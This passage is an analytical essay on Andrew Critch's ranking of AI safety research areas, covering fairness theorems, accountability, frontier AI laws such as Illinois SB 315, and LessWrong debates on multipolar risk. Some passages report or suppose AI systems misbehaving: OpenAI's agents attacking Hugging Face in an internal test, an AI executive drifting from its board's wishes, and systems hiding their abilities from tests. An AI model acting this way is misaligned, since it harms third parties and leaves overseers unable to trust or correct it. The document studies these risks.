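Some researchers have asked the public for general rules instead of ratings. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, used public input to write the principles for training a language model. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must still combine people's suggestions and decide what to do when two principles conflict. Other researchers use AI to help people reach agreement themselves. One system, the Habermas machine, mediates group discussions. This approach is closer to Christiano's idea of using AI to strengthen existing institutions,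 and it leaves the final decision with people.

### One subject with two scores

These results make it harder to defend the gap between Critch's scores for preference learning (1) and computational social choice (7), because RLHF with many raters belongs to both areas. A researcher who corrects RLHF's voting rule improves a commercial training method and also helps a system treat its users more fairly. Critch could answer that most work on RLHF ignores the voting rule, so typical contributions still deserve a low score. He could also argue that companies have little reason to fix the rule, since customers are unlikely to notice which one a chatbot's developers used.

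The research also covers only part of what Critch wanted. Nearly all of it concerns how one system should learn from many people, whereas his forecast was about holding large numbers of systems to account when they have different owners and interact too quickly for anyone to follow. Conitzer and colleagues discuss creating several AI systems for groups that disagree, but they warn that the systems might come into conflict and suggest that it may be best to avoid having several with competing goals. Avoiding this will not be possible if Critch's second step is right.

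Critch expected the field's neglect score to fall only from 5 in 2020 to 4 in 2030, because he thought the need for it would grow along with its popularity. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues wrote that there had been little work connecting computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI, but two years later there was enough for a survey, so progress on applying it to chatbot training has been quick. Critch's forecast of a large remaining gap looks sound for the accountability of whole economies of algorithms, which he saw as the more important future demand.

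## Fairness and accountability, rated 6 and 8

Fairness research addresses the problem that even a sound voting rule can treat some people badly. Accountability research addresses who must answer for the results, which the voting rule doesn't settle.

### Four hopes for fairness research

Critch hoped that work on fairness would reduce existential risk in four ways:

- Researchers practise encoding a value that serves a whole society, in a form most people can accept.
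- They "take off their blinders" and notice the society around their inventions, which gives them a stronger sense of civic responsibility.
- They become more sensitive to unfair uses of power. Critch argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving all of humanity a say. Debates about fairness also tend to spread resources more evenly, which makes it harder for one group to control powerful AI and become a single point of failure for the world.
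- They show that companies can meet a demand the public is already making, which makes AI as a whole easier to govern.

The hopes about researchers' habits resemble his case for human-robot interaction, and he gave no more evidence for them. The hope about power fits poorly with most definitions of fairness in the field, which compare one group with another. A system that gave everybody on Earth the same 1% chance of dying would treat all groups equally. Critch objects to such a system because nobody asked the people it endangers, and a researcher could spend years comparing error rates without considering who takes part in a decision.

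In the comments, Critch gave a simpler reason: when things are fairer, people fight less, and that is safer. Researchers hadn't agreed on the best definition of fairness, but he cared more that technical researchers were thinking about it at all.

### Why no formula for fairness satisfies everyone

Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A 500 would default, and in group B 200 would, so the groups' *base rates* are 50% and 20%. The program works equally well for both groups by two sensible standards. In each group, 80% of the people it flags would default, and it misses 20% of the people who would default.

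| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters the program misses | 100 | 40 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Reliable applicants the program flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable applicants it flags by mistake | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan by mistake as a reliable applicant in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic:

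FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, FNR is the share of true cases the program misses, and FPR is the share of reliable people it flags by mistake. In the example, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.25 and 1 − FNR is 0.8, which multiply to 0.2 for both groups. Only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, at 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the FPR is 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

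The bank could equalise the mistakes by flagging another 120 reliable applicants in group B. But then only half of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A, and loan officers would learn to take flags in group B less seriously.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

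- A score means the same thing in both groups, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% default in each.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, since it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

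Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both were right by their own standards. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups and COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each, then by her formula the rate of mistaken high-risk ratings would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS actually missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

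The theorems don't show which standard a court should give up. Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept, and argued that the harm depends on what people do with a rating. Among defendants who wouldn't reoffend, a tool might wrongly rate 20% of one group and 5% of another as high-risk. If that rating adds four years to a sentence, the mistakes add an average of 0.6 more years in the first group than in the second. If the rating brings extra support instead, a mistaken one may benefit the defendant. The base rates may also be misleading, because researchers usually count a new arrest as reoffending. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will rise even when its behaviour is no different.

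Critch listed the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues as a good example of fairness research because it deals with a value that is hard to codify. In his theory of governance demands, research helps by showing that companies can do what society wants. The paper complicates this theory because it proved that no company can meet several reasonable demands at once. A legislator who knows this can choose a demand that companies can meet, but a company can cite the theorem to argue that nobody should regulate fairness at all.

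### Little contact with catastrophic risk

Critch acknowledged that researchers had done most fairness work without existential safety in mind, and he hoped that more people who cared about both would learn the field. Suppose, for example, that a treaty on AI relies on a program that flags data centres for possible violations. If half of one country's sites break the rules and a fifth of another's do, the bank's figures apply unchanged. The program would falsely accuse honest sites in the first country four times as often as those in the second, and the first country's government could call the inspections biased even though the program was equally accurate in both countries. Negotiators who knew the theorem could agree beforehand on which standard the program should meet.

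There are few signs of such transfers. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023), presented at a Stanford conference on existential risk, attempts to connect the two subjects. But no fairness theorem has become a familiar tool for preventing catastrophes.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They examined 6,442 papers in the two fields from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, counting fairness as part of ethics. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Sorting papers by keywords, as they did, is a rough method. The fields may also be less separate than the 83% figure suggests, since 51% of authors with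 at least two papers had used keywords from both.

Roytburg and Miller also described why the communities distrust each other. Some ethics researchers think speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers think calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* likewise found that fairness and bias were mainly subjects for AI ethics papers.

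National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes American law as having similarly developed on two separate tracks. Colorado's governor signed a law in May 2024 on AI used for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. Laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful systems came later, and Illinois modelled its own on those of California and New York. Colorado's law may still have made state regulation of AI seem more normal, which is the indirect benefit Critch hoped for, but the later laws regulate different companies by different means.

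### From opaque models to opaque companies

Critch scored accountability two points higher than fairness. His argument has five points:

1. AI companies are "black boxes" to the rest of society. In private laboratories they can build almost anything, including things that could do the public serious harm.
2. Society doesn't let drug companies handle dangerous pathogens on those terms, and it should soon stop letting AI companies develop powerful algorithms on them.
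3. AI models are black boxes even to their makers, which has made some researchers uneasy enough to hold conferences on accountability.
4. If more researchers work on accountability, this unease may spread from opaque models to opaque companies, and reach employees and regulators.
5. If AI services come to run much of the economy, automated methods of accountability can make those services safer for everybody else.

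In 2020, Critch knew of virtually no public rules against deliberately building a misaligned superintelligence in a private laboratory, or a powerful tool for predicting and controlling people. By contrast, a company that wants to develop a synthetic virus generally needs a certificate showing that it can handle one safely. It must also follow standard safety procedures and let outside auditors check that it does. Nobody would accept a drug company's promise to write its own rules and never release the virus. Critch thought the comparison fit because several AI companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, which he expected to be far more dangerous than most viruses if it got out.

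The comparison has since become stronger, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the question of a product release arose. It is weaker in that AI developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, whereas biologists can usually name the virus a laboratory is working with and look up how it spreads. A regulator who wanted to certify AI laboratories in advance would therefore need a way to predict how dangerous their next system will be, which technical research could provide.

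The idea that researchers who dislike opaque models will also come to dislike opaque companies is a guess about psychology. As evidence of growing unease, Critch cited a 2018 proposal that reviewers should make computer scientists discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, referred to the proposal in its 2020 guidance to authors. But a researcher can dislike opaque models because they are hard to fix, and still not want her employer opened to inspection.

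One early reader found the connection persuasive. The blog post *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) welcomed Critch's explanation of how work on accountability and governance could help existential safety. Its writer, a former colleague of Critch's at CHAI who worked in those areas, admitted to being biased. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examined, institutional transparency was a topic only in AI ethics. Critch had addressed his post to safety researchers, but by 2026 their attitudes had apparently not changed much in the way he wanted.

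In an economy of AI services, automated accountability would check that no participant privately develops dangerous technology without following procedures that the public has approved and auditors can inspect. It would also detect and correct harmful behaviour by groups of systems, such as extreme pollution or resource use. In the example of 100 factories on one river, it would detect that the total was too high even though every factory was within its limit.

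Accountability scored only 3 for educational value because little technical work had been done on it. This is compatible with its top score for helpfulness, since a contribution can matter more when hardly anyone has made one. One of Critch's example papers, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, proposes formal definitions of blameworthiness, intention and moral responsibility. Critch disagreed with the definitions but was glad that the title began with "Towards". Students can't learn much from a field that has no settled definition of blame, though they might help to develop one. Critch hoped the low educational score wouldn't put anyone off the area.

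### Filan on unjust demands

Daniel Filan thought Critch was too favourable to governance demands, especially demands for accountability, which Critch seemed to him to treat as good by default. Filan expected many demands for accountability to do little for existential safety. When companies capture their regulator, for instance, the rules tend to be too lenient for established companies and too strict for newcomers. He also worried about rules made by people who neither understand an activity nor care whether others can pursue it legitimately.

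Much of the exchange concerned the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Critch called it far from perfect but a very good step, because it gave the public a starting position in bargaining with technology companies over data. Governments could improve the rules later without first having to argue about whether to have any.

Filan thought this confused the people of Europe with the European Union. He argued that a company's board already makes it serve the interests of some people, and EU regulation makes it serve some interests of others. He wanted to know whether the new arrangement was better, and thought the details were especially important if the law was to be a precedent. He did accept Critch's point that giving many more people the power to make demands would probably improve existential safety, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders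 may be less biased than employees about how dangerous a company's technology is.

Critch replied that he valued the GDPR because governments had started to decide what companies may design their systems to reason about, especially how far those systems may reason about people. Limits on access to personal data were a first step. He expected society would eventually need limits on what systems do with the data, such as a ban on using it to manipulate people.

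Critch also saw a gap in data rules. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, without human data. A law about data wouldn't cover such a system, so Critch wanted companies to be accountable for private uses of computing power as well. He left open when governments should begin to restrict those uses.

### Holtman on paper trails

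Koen Holtman accepted that researchers should prepare for governance demands, but he thought campaigners and politicians could immediately demand audits of AI companies' paper records, as regulators already do with companies that make medical equipment. In his own ranking he moved corrigibility up, because he saw no low-tech alternative to research on how to correct a system or shut it down. He also advised safety researchers to read about how other dangerous industries have managed, or failed to manage, their risks.

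Critch's comparison with pathogens partly supports Holtman. Certificates, standard procedures and outside audits are ways of organising people, and drug regulators introduced them without machine-learning research.

Laws passed since 2020 allow a rough test of the two views. Critch's view predicts that lawmakers ask whether companies can meet a proposed duty, and that research helps persuade them that companies can. Holtman's view predicts that lawmakers act when they have a political reason to, and that they mostly impose duties that ordinary record-keeping and auditing can satisfy.

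### Laws that ask for documents

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI systems, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Parts of the EU's AI Act impose similar duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), all three generally make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Common duties also include transparency reports, descriptions of internal governance, and incident reports.

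This looks much more like Holtman's paper trail than a set of technical breakthroughs. A company can report on how it manages risk whatever the state of research, but a report on tests for dangerous abilities is of little use if the tests don't work. Research seems to have had more effect on how much the public can learn from the documents than on whether lawmakers could ask for them.

The laws also differ from Holtman's medical example, where the regulator can keep a product off the market. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise a company's precautions but doesn't by itself stop a release.

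A voluntary White House accord with AI companies followed in September 2026. The accord is little evidence of feasibility, because companies can sign a promise without anyone showing that it would work as a legal duty. It could still matter to Critch's theory if its terms became a professional standard, since he counted professional standards as well as laws.

### Illinois and the question of feasibility

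Illinois offers a better test because its law adds a requirement that some companies' representatives disputed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the largest developers must pay an independent third party to audit them every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

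CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that lawmakers considered whether audits were possible. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards or certificates existed. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said a working group of lawmakers had investigated whether anyone could do the audits and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary abilities. He said this made the sponsors comfortable keeping the audit requirement.

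Critch's theory correctly predicts that lawmakers will care about feasibility and that an industry group will dispute it. But the existence of firms that could do the work settled the matter, and Didech cited no research result. Technical research may have contributed indirectly, since specialist auditors need methods for testing AI systems and some of those methods came from researchers, though an accounting firm's experience of checking whether companies follow their own procedures does not come from machine learning.

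Lawmakers also addressed the remaining doubts by amending the bill. CBS News reports that the amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. So a legislature can require something before the methods are complete and leave time to develop them. The law then creates demand for research, reversing the order Critch emphasised.

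The scope of the audits also limits the support for Critch. Auditors will judge whether a company complies with its own published safety framework. If a company promises ten tests in its framework, an auditor can confirm from records and staff interviews that it ran them. Whether those tests would catch a system that hides its abilities is a scientific question. TechNet's complaint about missing standards is strongest on this question, and better interpretability would help answer it.

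Incidents and politics seem to explain the timing better than research does. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and the use of AI in an attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said that Illinois wouldn't wait for Congress, and CBS News reports that she didn't want to repeat the slow response to social media. The public case for the law depended on harm that had happened or seemed close, but politicians choose reasons that will persuade voters and may have left out technical advice they received in private.

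### How close the law comes to Critch's model

Illinois adopted some of what Critch wanted. Its law defines a covered developer by computing power, so it would still apply to the developer of a system that learned without human data. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also covers risks from a company's internal use of its models. Independent auditors will inspect AI companies, as they inspect companies that handle pathogens.

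Companies still write their own safety frameworks, an arrangement Critch said nobody would accept from a drug company. The law's main duties don't include getting a licence before developing a powerful system. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn far more.

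The state laws also bear on the dispute about starting the process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, then added audits and stronger whistleblower protections. This fits Critch's claim that a first law makes the next one easier to improve. It also fits Filan's warning about details, because states that copy the original definitions would also copy any mistakes in them. WTOP News reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough for their shared rules to work as a national standard.

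The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which might mean they expected to comply with it more easily than future rivals would. However, its heaviest duties fall on high-revenue companies and spare small newcomers, which is the opposite of the pattern Filan described. Pritzker blamed the lack of a federal law on special interests that he said profit when the industry is unregulated. If he was right, captured politicians can block accountability as well as distort it.

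None of these laws directly addresses the risks that Critch ranked highest. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk by whether one developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That definition suits an attack carried out with a particular system. In Critch's production web, or on the overloaded river, each company's share of the harm may be too small for a court to call material. Dividing responsibility among many interacting systems is still mostly a research problem, and ordinary audits of single companies won't solve it. Critch's forecast that accountability would still have a neglect score of 5 in 2030, the second highest in the table, looks reasonable.

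## How the ranking changes with other views of the risk

Most of Critch's scores depend on how much danger would remain if every AI system did what its user wanted. If most of it would remain, preference learning accomplishes little, while social choice and accountability matter a great deal; the order should roughly reverse if most of it would disappear. Interpretability is less sensitive to this question, because the same tools might help a developer detect that a system is hiding its goals and help a rival country confirm that the system complies with a treaty.

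In his first comment under the post, Paul Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual opinions came from unusual estimates of how large various risks were. He said that an argument about the relative size of those risks would do most to change his own view.

### Kosoy's three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy set out the assumptions most systematically, in another comment under Critch's post. She compared the pace of three kinds of progress: in what AI can do, in aligning one system with one user ("atomic" alignment), and in aligning all AI systems together with society ("social" alignment). Social alignment is close to the loose sense of the word that Critch had set aside. She described three possible outcomes:

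- AI serves nobody. Atomic alignment falls behind AI's abilities, and the future contains virtually nothing that people value.
- AI serves a few. Atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, so a minority gains absolute power and abuses it. Rival factions may also go to war.
- AI serves society. Both kinds of alignment keep up, and everyone benefits.

Kosoy thought each outcome was arguably better than the one before, though she could imagine cases in which rule by a few would be worse than a future with nothing of value. She then listed the factors that should set researchers' priorities:

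- Default pace: if companies will solve atomic alignment in time anyway, additional researchers should work on social alignment.
- Difficulty: if atomic alignment is hard, and social alignment becomes easy once researchers have solved it, they should work on atomic alignment.
- Dependence: if nobody can make progress on social alignment before atomic alignment reaches some milestone, researchers should concentrate on that milestone for now.
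- The harm from rule by a few: if it would be tolerable for everyone else, preventing the outcome in which AI serves nobody becomes more important.

Critch's case rests mainly on how fast research would progress by default, because he expected companies to solve atomic alignment for commercial reasons. Nisan and Rohin Shah disputed his view of how the research areas depend on each other, arguing that good governance would itself need preference learning. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus and asked for more detailed arguments about each factor.

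A commenter posting as Gurkenglas was less worried about the harm from rule by a few. People usually value extra resources less the more they already have, so competitors for control of AI would all do better on average if the eventual winner shared with the losers. They might not need to sign an agreement, because a winner with very capable AI could work out which rivals would have shared if they had won, and reward them. This is a form of *acausal trade*, in which parties cooperate by predicting each other without communicating. Kosoy agreed that it might help, but thought people understood it too poorly to rely on it. She also pointed out that small donors to an AI project, who never had a realistic chance of controlling the technology, would have little to trade.

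### How fast, and how many powerful systems

Another commenter, Ofer, supposed that Critch would be more optimistic about the single/single areas if he expected a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in what AI can do. A developer only slightly ahead of the others might then control a system that nobody could resist. Whether the system obeyed its developer would matter a great deal, and there might be no rival systems for it to interact with.

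In his later review of the post, Raymond Arnold similarly contrasted Critch's outlook with one he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and much of LessWrong, though he warned that he was guessing at both. In the second outlook, whoever first builds AI with general human-level ability gains a decisive advantage, and working with existing institutions is mostly a waste of time because they are stuck in bad habits that nobody can change alone. In Critch's outlook, AI arrives in smaller and initially weaker pieces, and the danger comes from their interactions. People then have both the time and the need to govern themselves better, which explains why Critch valued areas such as fairness.

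Critch's later work suggests that speed alone wouldn't have changed his mind. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats the speed of a takeoff and the number of powers involved as separate questions, and some of its stories involve fast takeoffs. In one, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The war can start whether a machine launches the weapons or an official launches them after a false report. More reliable detectors would make it less likely, but Critch also blamed deterring threats with threats. In a fast version of the production web, automated trading organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

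Kosoy thought a lot depended on how much additional power a developer can buy with additional investment. She described a range of cases:

- Heavy investment produces one system that is far stronger than all others. Whoever controls it has all the power, so it must either be democratic by design or have very secure limits on who can use it.
- There are several powerful systems, but far fewer than there are people. These systems need to be good at coordinating with each other.
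- Investment makes less difference, and personal AI systems together are as powerful as those of companies and governments. Even then, she expected organisations with capital to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant, unless regulation spread access to AI.

This complicates Ofer's point. A single dominant system would make alignment essential, but deciding whose wishes it should follow, a social choice problem, would also matter more. A fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for preference learning but doesn't clearly weaken the case for social choice. Research on cooperation between AI systems, which Critch scored 2, would lose the most value.

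### A weighted example

An example with invented scores shows how much the ranking depends on these estimates. Suppose preference learning scores 7 for its value against failures of single systems and 1 for its value against multipolar failures, while social choice scores 1 and 7. Each area's overall score is the average of its two scores, weighted by how much of the total risk comes from each kind of failure.

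If single-system failures make up 30% of the risk, preference learning scores 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.8, and social choice scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.2. At 50% they both score 4, and above that preference learning scores higher. An area that scored 6 against both kinds of failure would beat both if that share was between about 17% and 83%. Someone who can't estimate the share therefore has a reason to prefer a field that helps with both, such as interpretability.

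Shah's estimates show that two people can agree about alignment and still rank the areas differently. He put the risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment at 10% if nobody made a special effort out of concern for the long-term future. His figure was that low mainly because companies already had strong incentives to prevent such failures, and he thought Critch might agree. If so, they would disagree mainly about whether society would govern AI well enough by default, and Shah was much more optimistic about this. The table combines Shah's 10% with three invented estimates of multipolar risk.

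| Single-system risk | Multipolar risk | Single-system share | Preference learning | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The shares should describe the risk that remains after companies do what they would do anyway. If single-system failures start as 60 of every 100 points of risk and commercial pressure removes three quarters of those 60, they make up 15 of the remaining 55 points, or 27%, and social choice leads by 5.4 to 2.6. A reader who considers misalignment the larger danger can therefore still accept Critch's order if she trusts companies to prevent most of it.

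Kosoy's point about dependence can change the result again. Suppose social choice research is useful only if alignment researchers first reach some milestone, and they have a 50% chance of reaching it in time. In the 30% case, social choice then falls from 5.2 to 2.6, just below preference learning.

### Would aligned companies harm their own shareholders?

Anyone using such weights has to decide which kind of failure a given disaster would be. Critch hoped his 2021 stories would persuade Kosoy to give more attention to social alignment. She replied that the automated companies in the production web seemed to be misaligned with their owners in the ordinary way, which would make the story an argument for ordinary alignment research.

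Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had that goal. He expected an aligned AI chief executive to explain the situation to the board and ask for help avoiding a catastrophe. If food and oxygen ran short, he thought the AI should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

Critch's best answer was that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, the AI running a company at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Directors of rival companies do the same. They would all prefer that everyone kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, and each board approves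 the gradual loss of control over its own company.

He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. Small failure rates add up, as with his million operations. If 99.99% of decisions are acceptable, a million decisions will include about 100 bad ones. How much this matters depends on whether people can reverse them.

Christiano replied that the AI in this story is plainly misaligned. It keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, which he considered a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

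The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "aligned", but it has practical consequences. Suppose that a company loses its customers if it is more than 2% slower than its rivals, and that meetings with the board slow it by 5%. The company could keep holding the meetings if alignment researchers reduced the slowdown to 1%. It could also keep holding them, without any technical progress, if an agreement required all the companies to do the same.

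Shah made a similar point when he compared the production web with a failure story that Christiano published soon afterwards. He found the two stories much alike, although Critch's emphasised poor coordination and Christiano's poor intent alignment. Fixing either problem would make both stories much less plausible. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought this mattered less than which subject each researcher found more interesting.

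Christiano also noticed that the companies in Critch's story adopt less reliable systems to gain an advantage, although Critch had treated reliability as the deciding factor in when companies release a system. Critch answered that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to benefit its owners, which may be far less reliable than human survival requires. With this answer, Critch makes his story more consistent but largely concedes Nisan's objection about slipshod alignment, which weakens the case for the lowest scores.

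Critch also described a scenario in which no AI system disobeys its users. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group emerges within one of them that cares more about efficiency. The group's AI makes that culture more productive, so the other culture copies its methods to keep up. In both cultures, people who are willing to give up human control gradually gain power.

Christiano asked why such a group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of her income when the average was 99%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is about 31%.

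Critch replied that groups with simple, shared values may cooperate more easily. Christiano couldn't see why American and Chinese manufacturers, for example, would cooperate better than their countries do, because a company that gave its knowledge to foreign rivals would lose money. They didn't settle the question. Christiano's objection is serious because Critch's answer requires people who don't value human control to have a particular advantage, and Critch never showed where it would come from.

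Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let the production web develop. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, so he argued that a few governments could force companies to slow down. Governments had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and he expected honest AI advisers to warn them in time.

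One commenter replied that leaders might trust well-meaning AI systems that were bad at bargaining, and that these systems could start a war nobody wanted by recommending automatic retaliation. Shulman thought that AI powerful enough to be trusted with such decisions should also be able to forecast the danger. His argument is most convincing for sudden threats that leaders expect to kill them, and less so for a slow loss of control that makes their countries richer in the meantime.

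### Critch's estimates after 2020

In this discussion Critch put the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures, in which two or more gradually give up control over their technology and with it their safety, at 10% or more. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier. He attributed the drop to computer scientists' greater willingness to discuss bad outcomes and to government pressure on technology companies.

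If these were the only two risks, and the larger were exactly 10%, a takeover by a single power would account for 23% of the total. The invented scores would then be 2.4 for preference learning and 5.6 for social choice, which gives an order close to Critch's. But Shulman pointed out that an AI rebellion could involve systems from several companies or countries. Better alignment of each system might still prevent such a disaster, so the number of systems involved is a poor guide to which research would help.

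Critch made two other claims at about this time that are similar but distinct. He estimated that the "plurality" of existential risk came from problems other than misaligned individual systems, and that the "majority" of extinction risk came from harmful agent-agnostic processes.

Critch's plurality is the largest share of the risk, but it could be less than half. The two categories also overlap, since companies in a race may deploy misaligned systems. Suppose harmful processes account for 60% of the risk, and a third of this also requires misaligned systems. Then only 40% of the risk comes from harmful processes in which every system serves its user, and better alignment might prevent much of the rest. So alignment research could be considerably more valuable than his scores suggest, even if his statements about the risk are true.

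Critch said he would change his advice to new researchers, and recommend alignment research over research on bargaining and cooperation, if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they wanted. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's own story try to do this but fail. OpenAI's difficulties with alignment in 2026, despite its clear efforts, give Christiano's reply some support.

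### Later reviews

LessWrong asks its users to vote on how valuable old posts have been. In the review of posts from 2020, Arnold wasn't sure he agreed with Critch's post but voted strongly for it, mainly because it showed how one experienced researcher chose between fields and how those choices fitted his view of the world.

Arnold wanted Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky to write similar posts, and expected them to start from radically different assumptions. He thought comparing such views would produce useful ideas even if the writers never agreed. He thought the important question was whether institutions can govern themselves in the presence of powerful AI, and he hoped for more public discussion of the disagreements behind it.

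In a brief review, Ben Pace said that he didn't really share Critch's perspective. He still gave the post a +4 and was glad to have read it, because it dealt with enough of the real problem and differed enough from other views he had heard. So both reviewers praised the post for making an outlook clear rather than for its scores.

Reviewers disagreed more sharply about the stories in Critch's 2021 post. One called the post among the most important ever written on how AI might lead to disaster, and assigned it to everyone he mentored, because it explained that a catastrophe doesn't require any single agent to take over. He still doubted the stories because they assume that much of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient, whereas large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Another reviewer replied that the biggest problems do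 come from agents with goals of their own, and that the post distracted from them.

### Rankings made by other methods

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote a list of 12 open problems as part of a series called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The list covers only problems that researchers can study by experiment without making AI more capable in general. Each problem has one to three dots each for importance, neglect and tractability (how readily research can make progress on it). Like Critch's scores, these are the personal judgements of the people who made the list. Nine of the 12 problems have the top mark for importance, so the problems differ mainly in their marks for neglect and tractability.

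Interpretability, which the list calls transparency, has three dots for importance but only one each for neglect and tractability. Hendrycks and his co-author thought the field already had plenty of funding and researchers but had never found a solid approach. Researchers had also missed goals they set for themselves, such as finding a function that someone else had hidden in a model. Hendrycks and his co-author didn't multiply the three ratings, but doing so would put transparency last, with 3 points. Critch, however, considered the field still fairly neglected in 2020.

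Cooperative AI has three dots for importance, three for neglect and one for tractability. The reasons resemble Critch's view of the risk, in which even if each very capable system faithfully served one person, the systems and their owners could still have conflicts that harmed them all. Hendrycks and his co-author also worried about collusion, and suggested giving systems a general disposition to help strangers. Such a disposition would benefit a large, open group but be of little use to a cartel. Critch's score of 2 for multi-agent reinforcement learning covers everything people were likely to do with that field, so it doesn't contradict a high rating for cooperative AI, which is narrower.

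They left out the kind of preference learning that teaches a system which film or summary someone likes. People prefer smarter systems, so teaching a system to satisfy such preferences also tends to make it more capable. They recommended teaching systems about lasting values such as wellbeing instead. Critch had also worried about speeding up AI, though his concern was earlier deployment.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used a different method for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate technical topics in their own areas of expertise, and 53 took part. The full list had 105 topics. Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each topic on a scale from 1 to 5:

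- Importance: solving the topic's main problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
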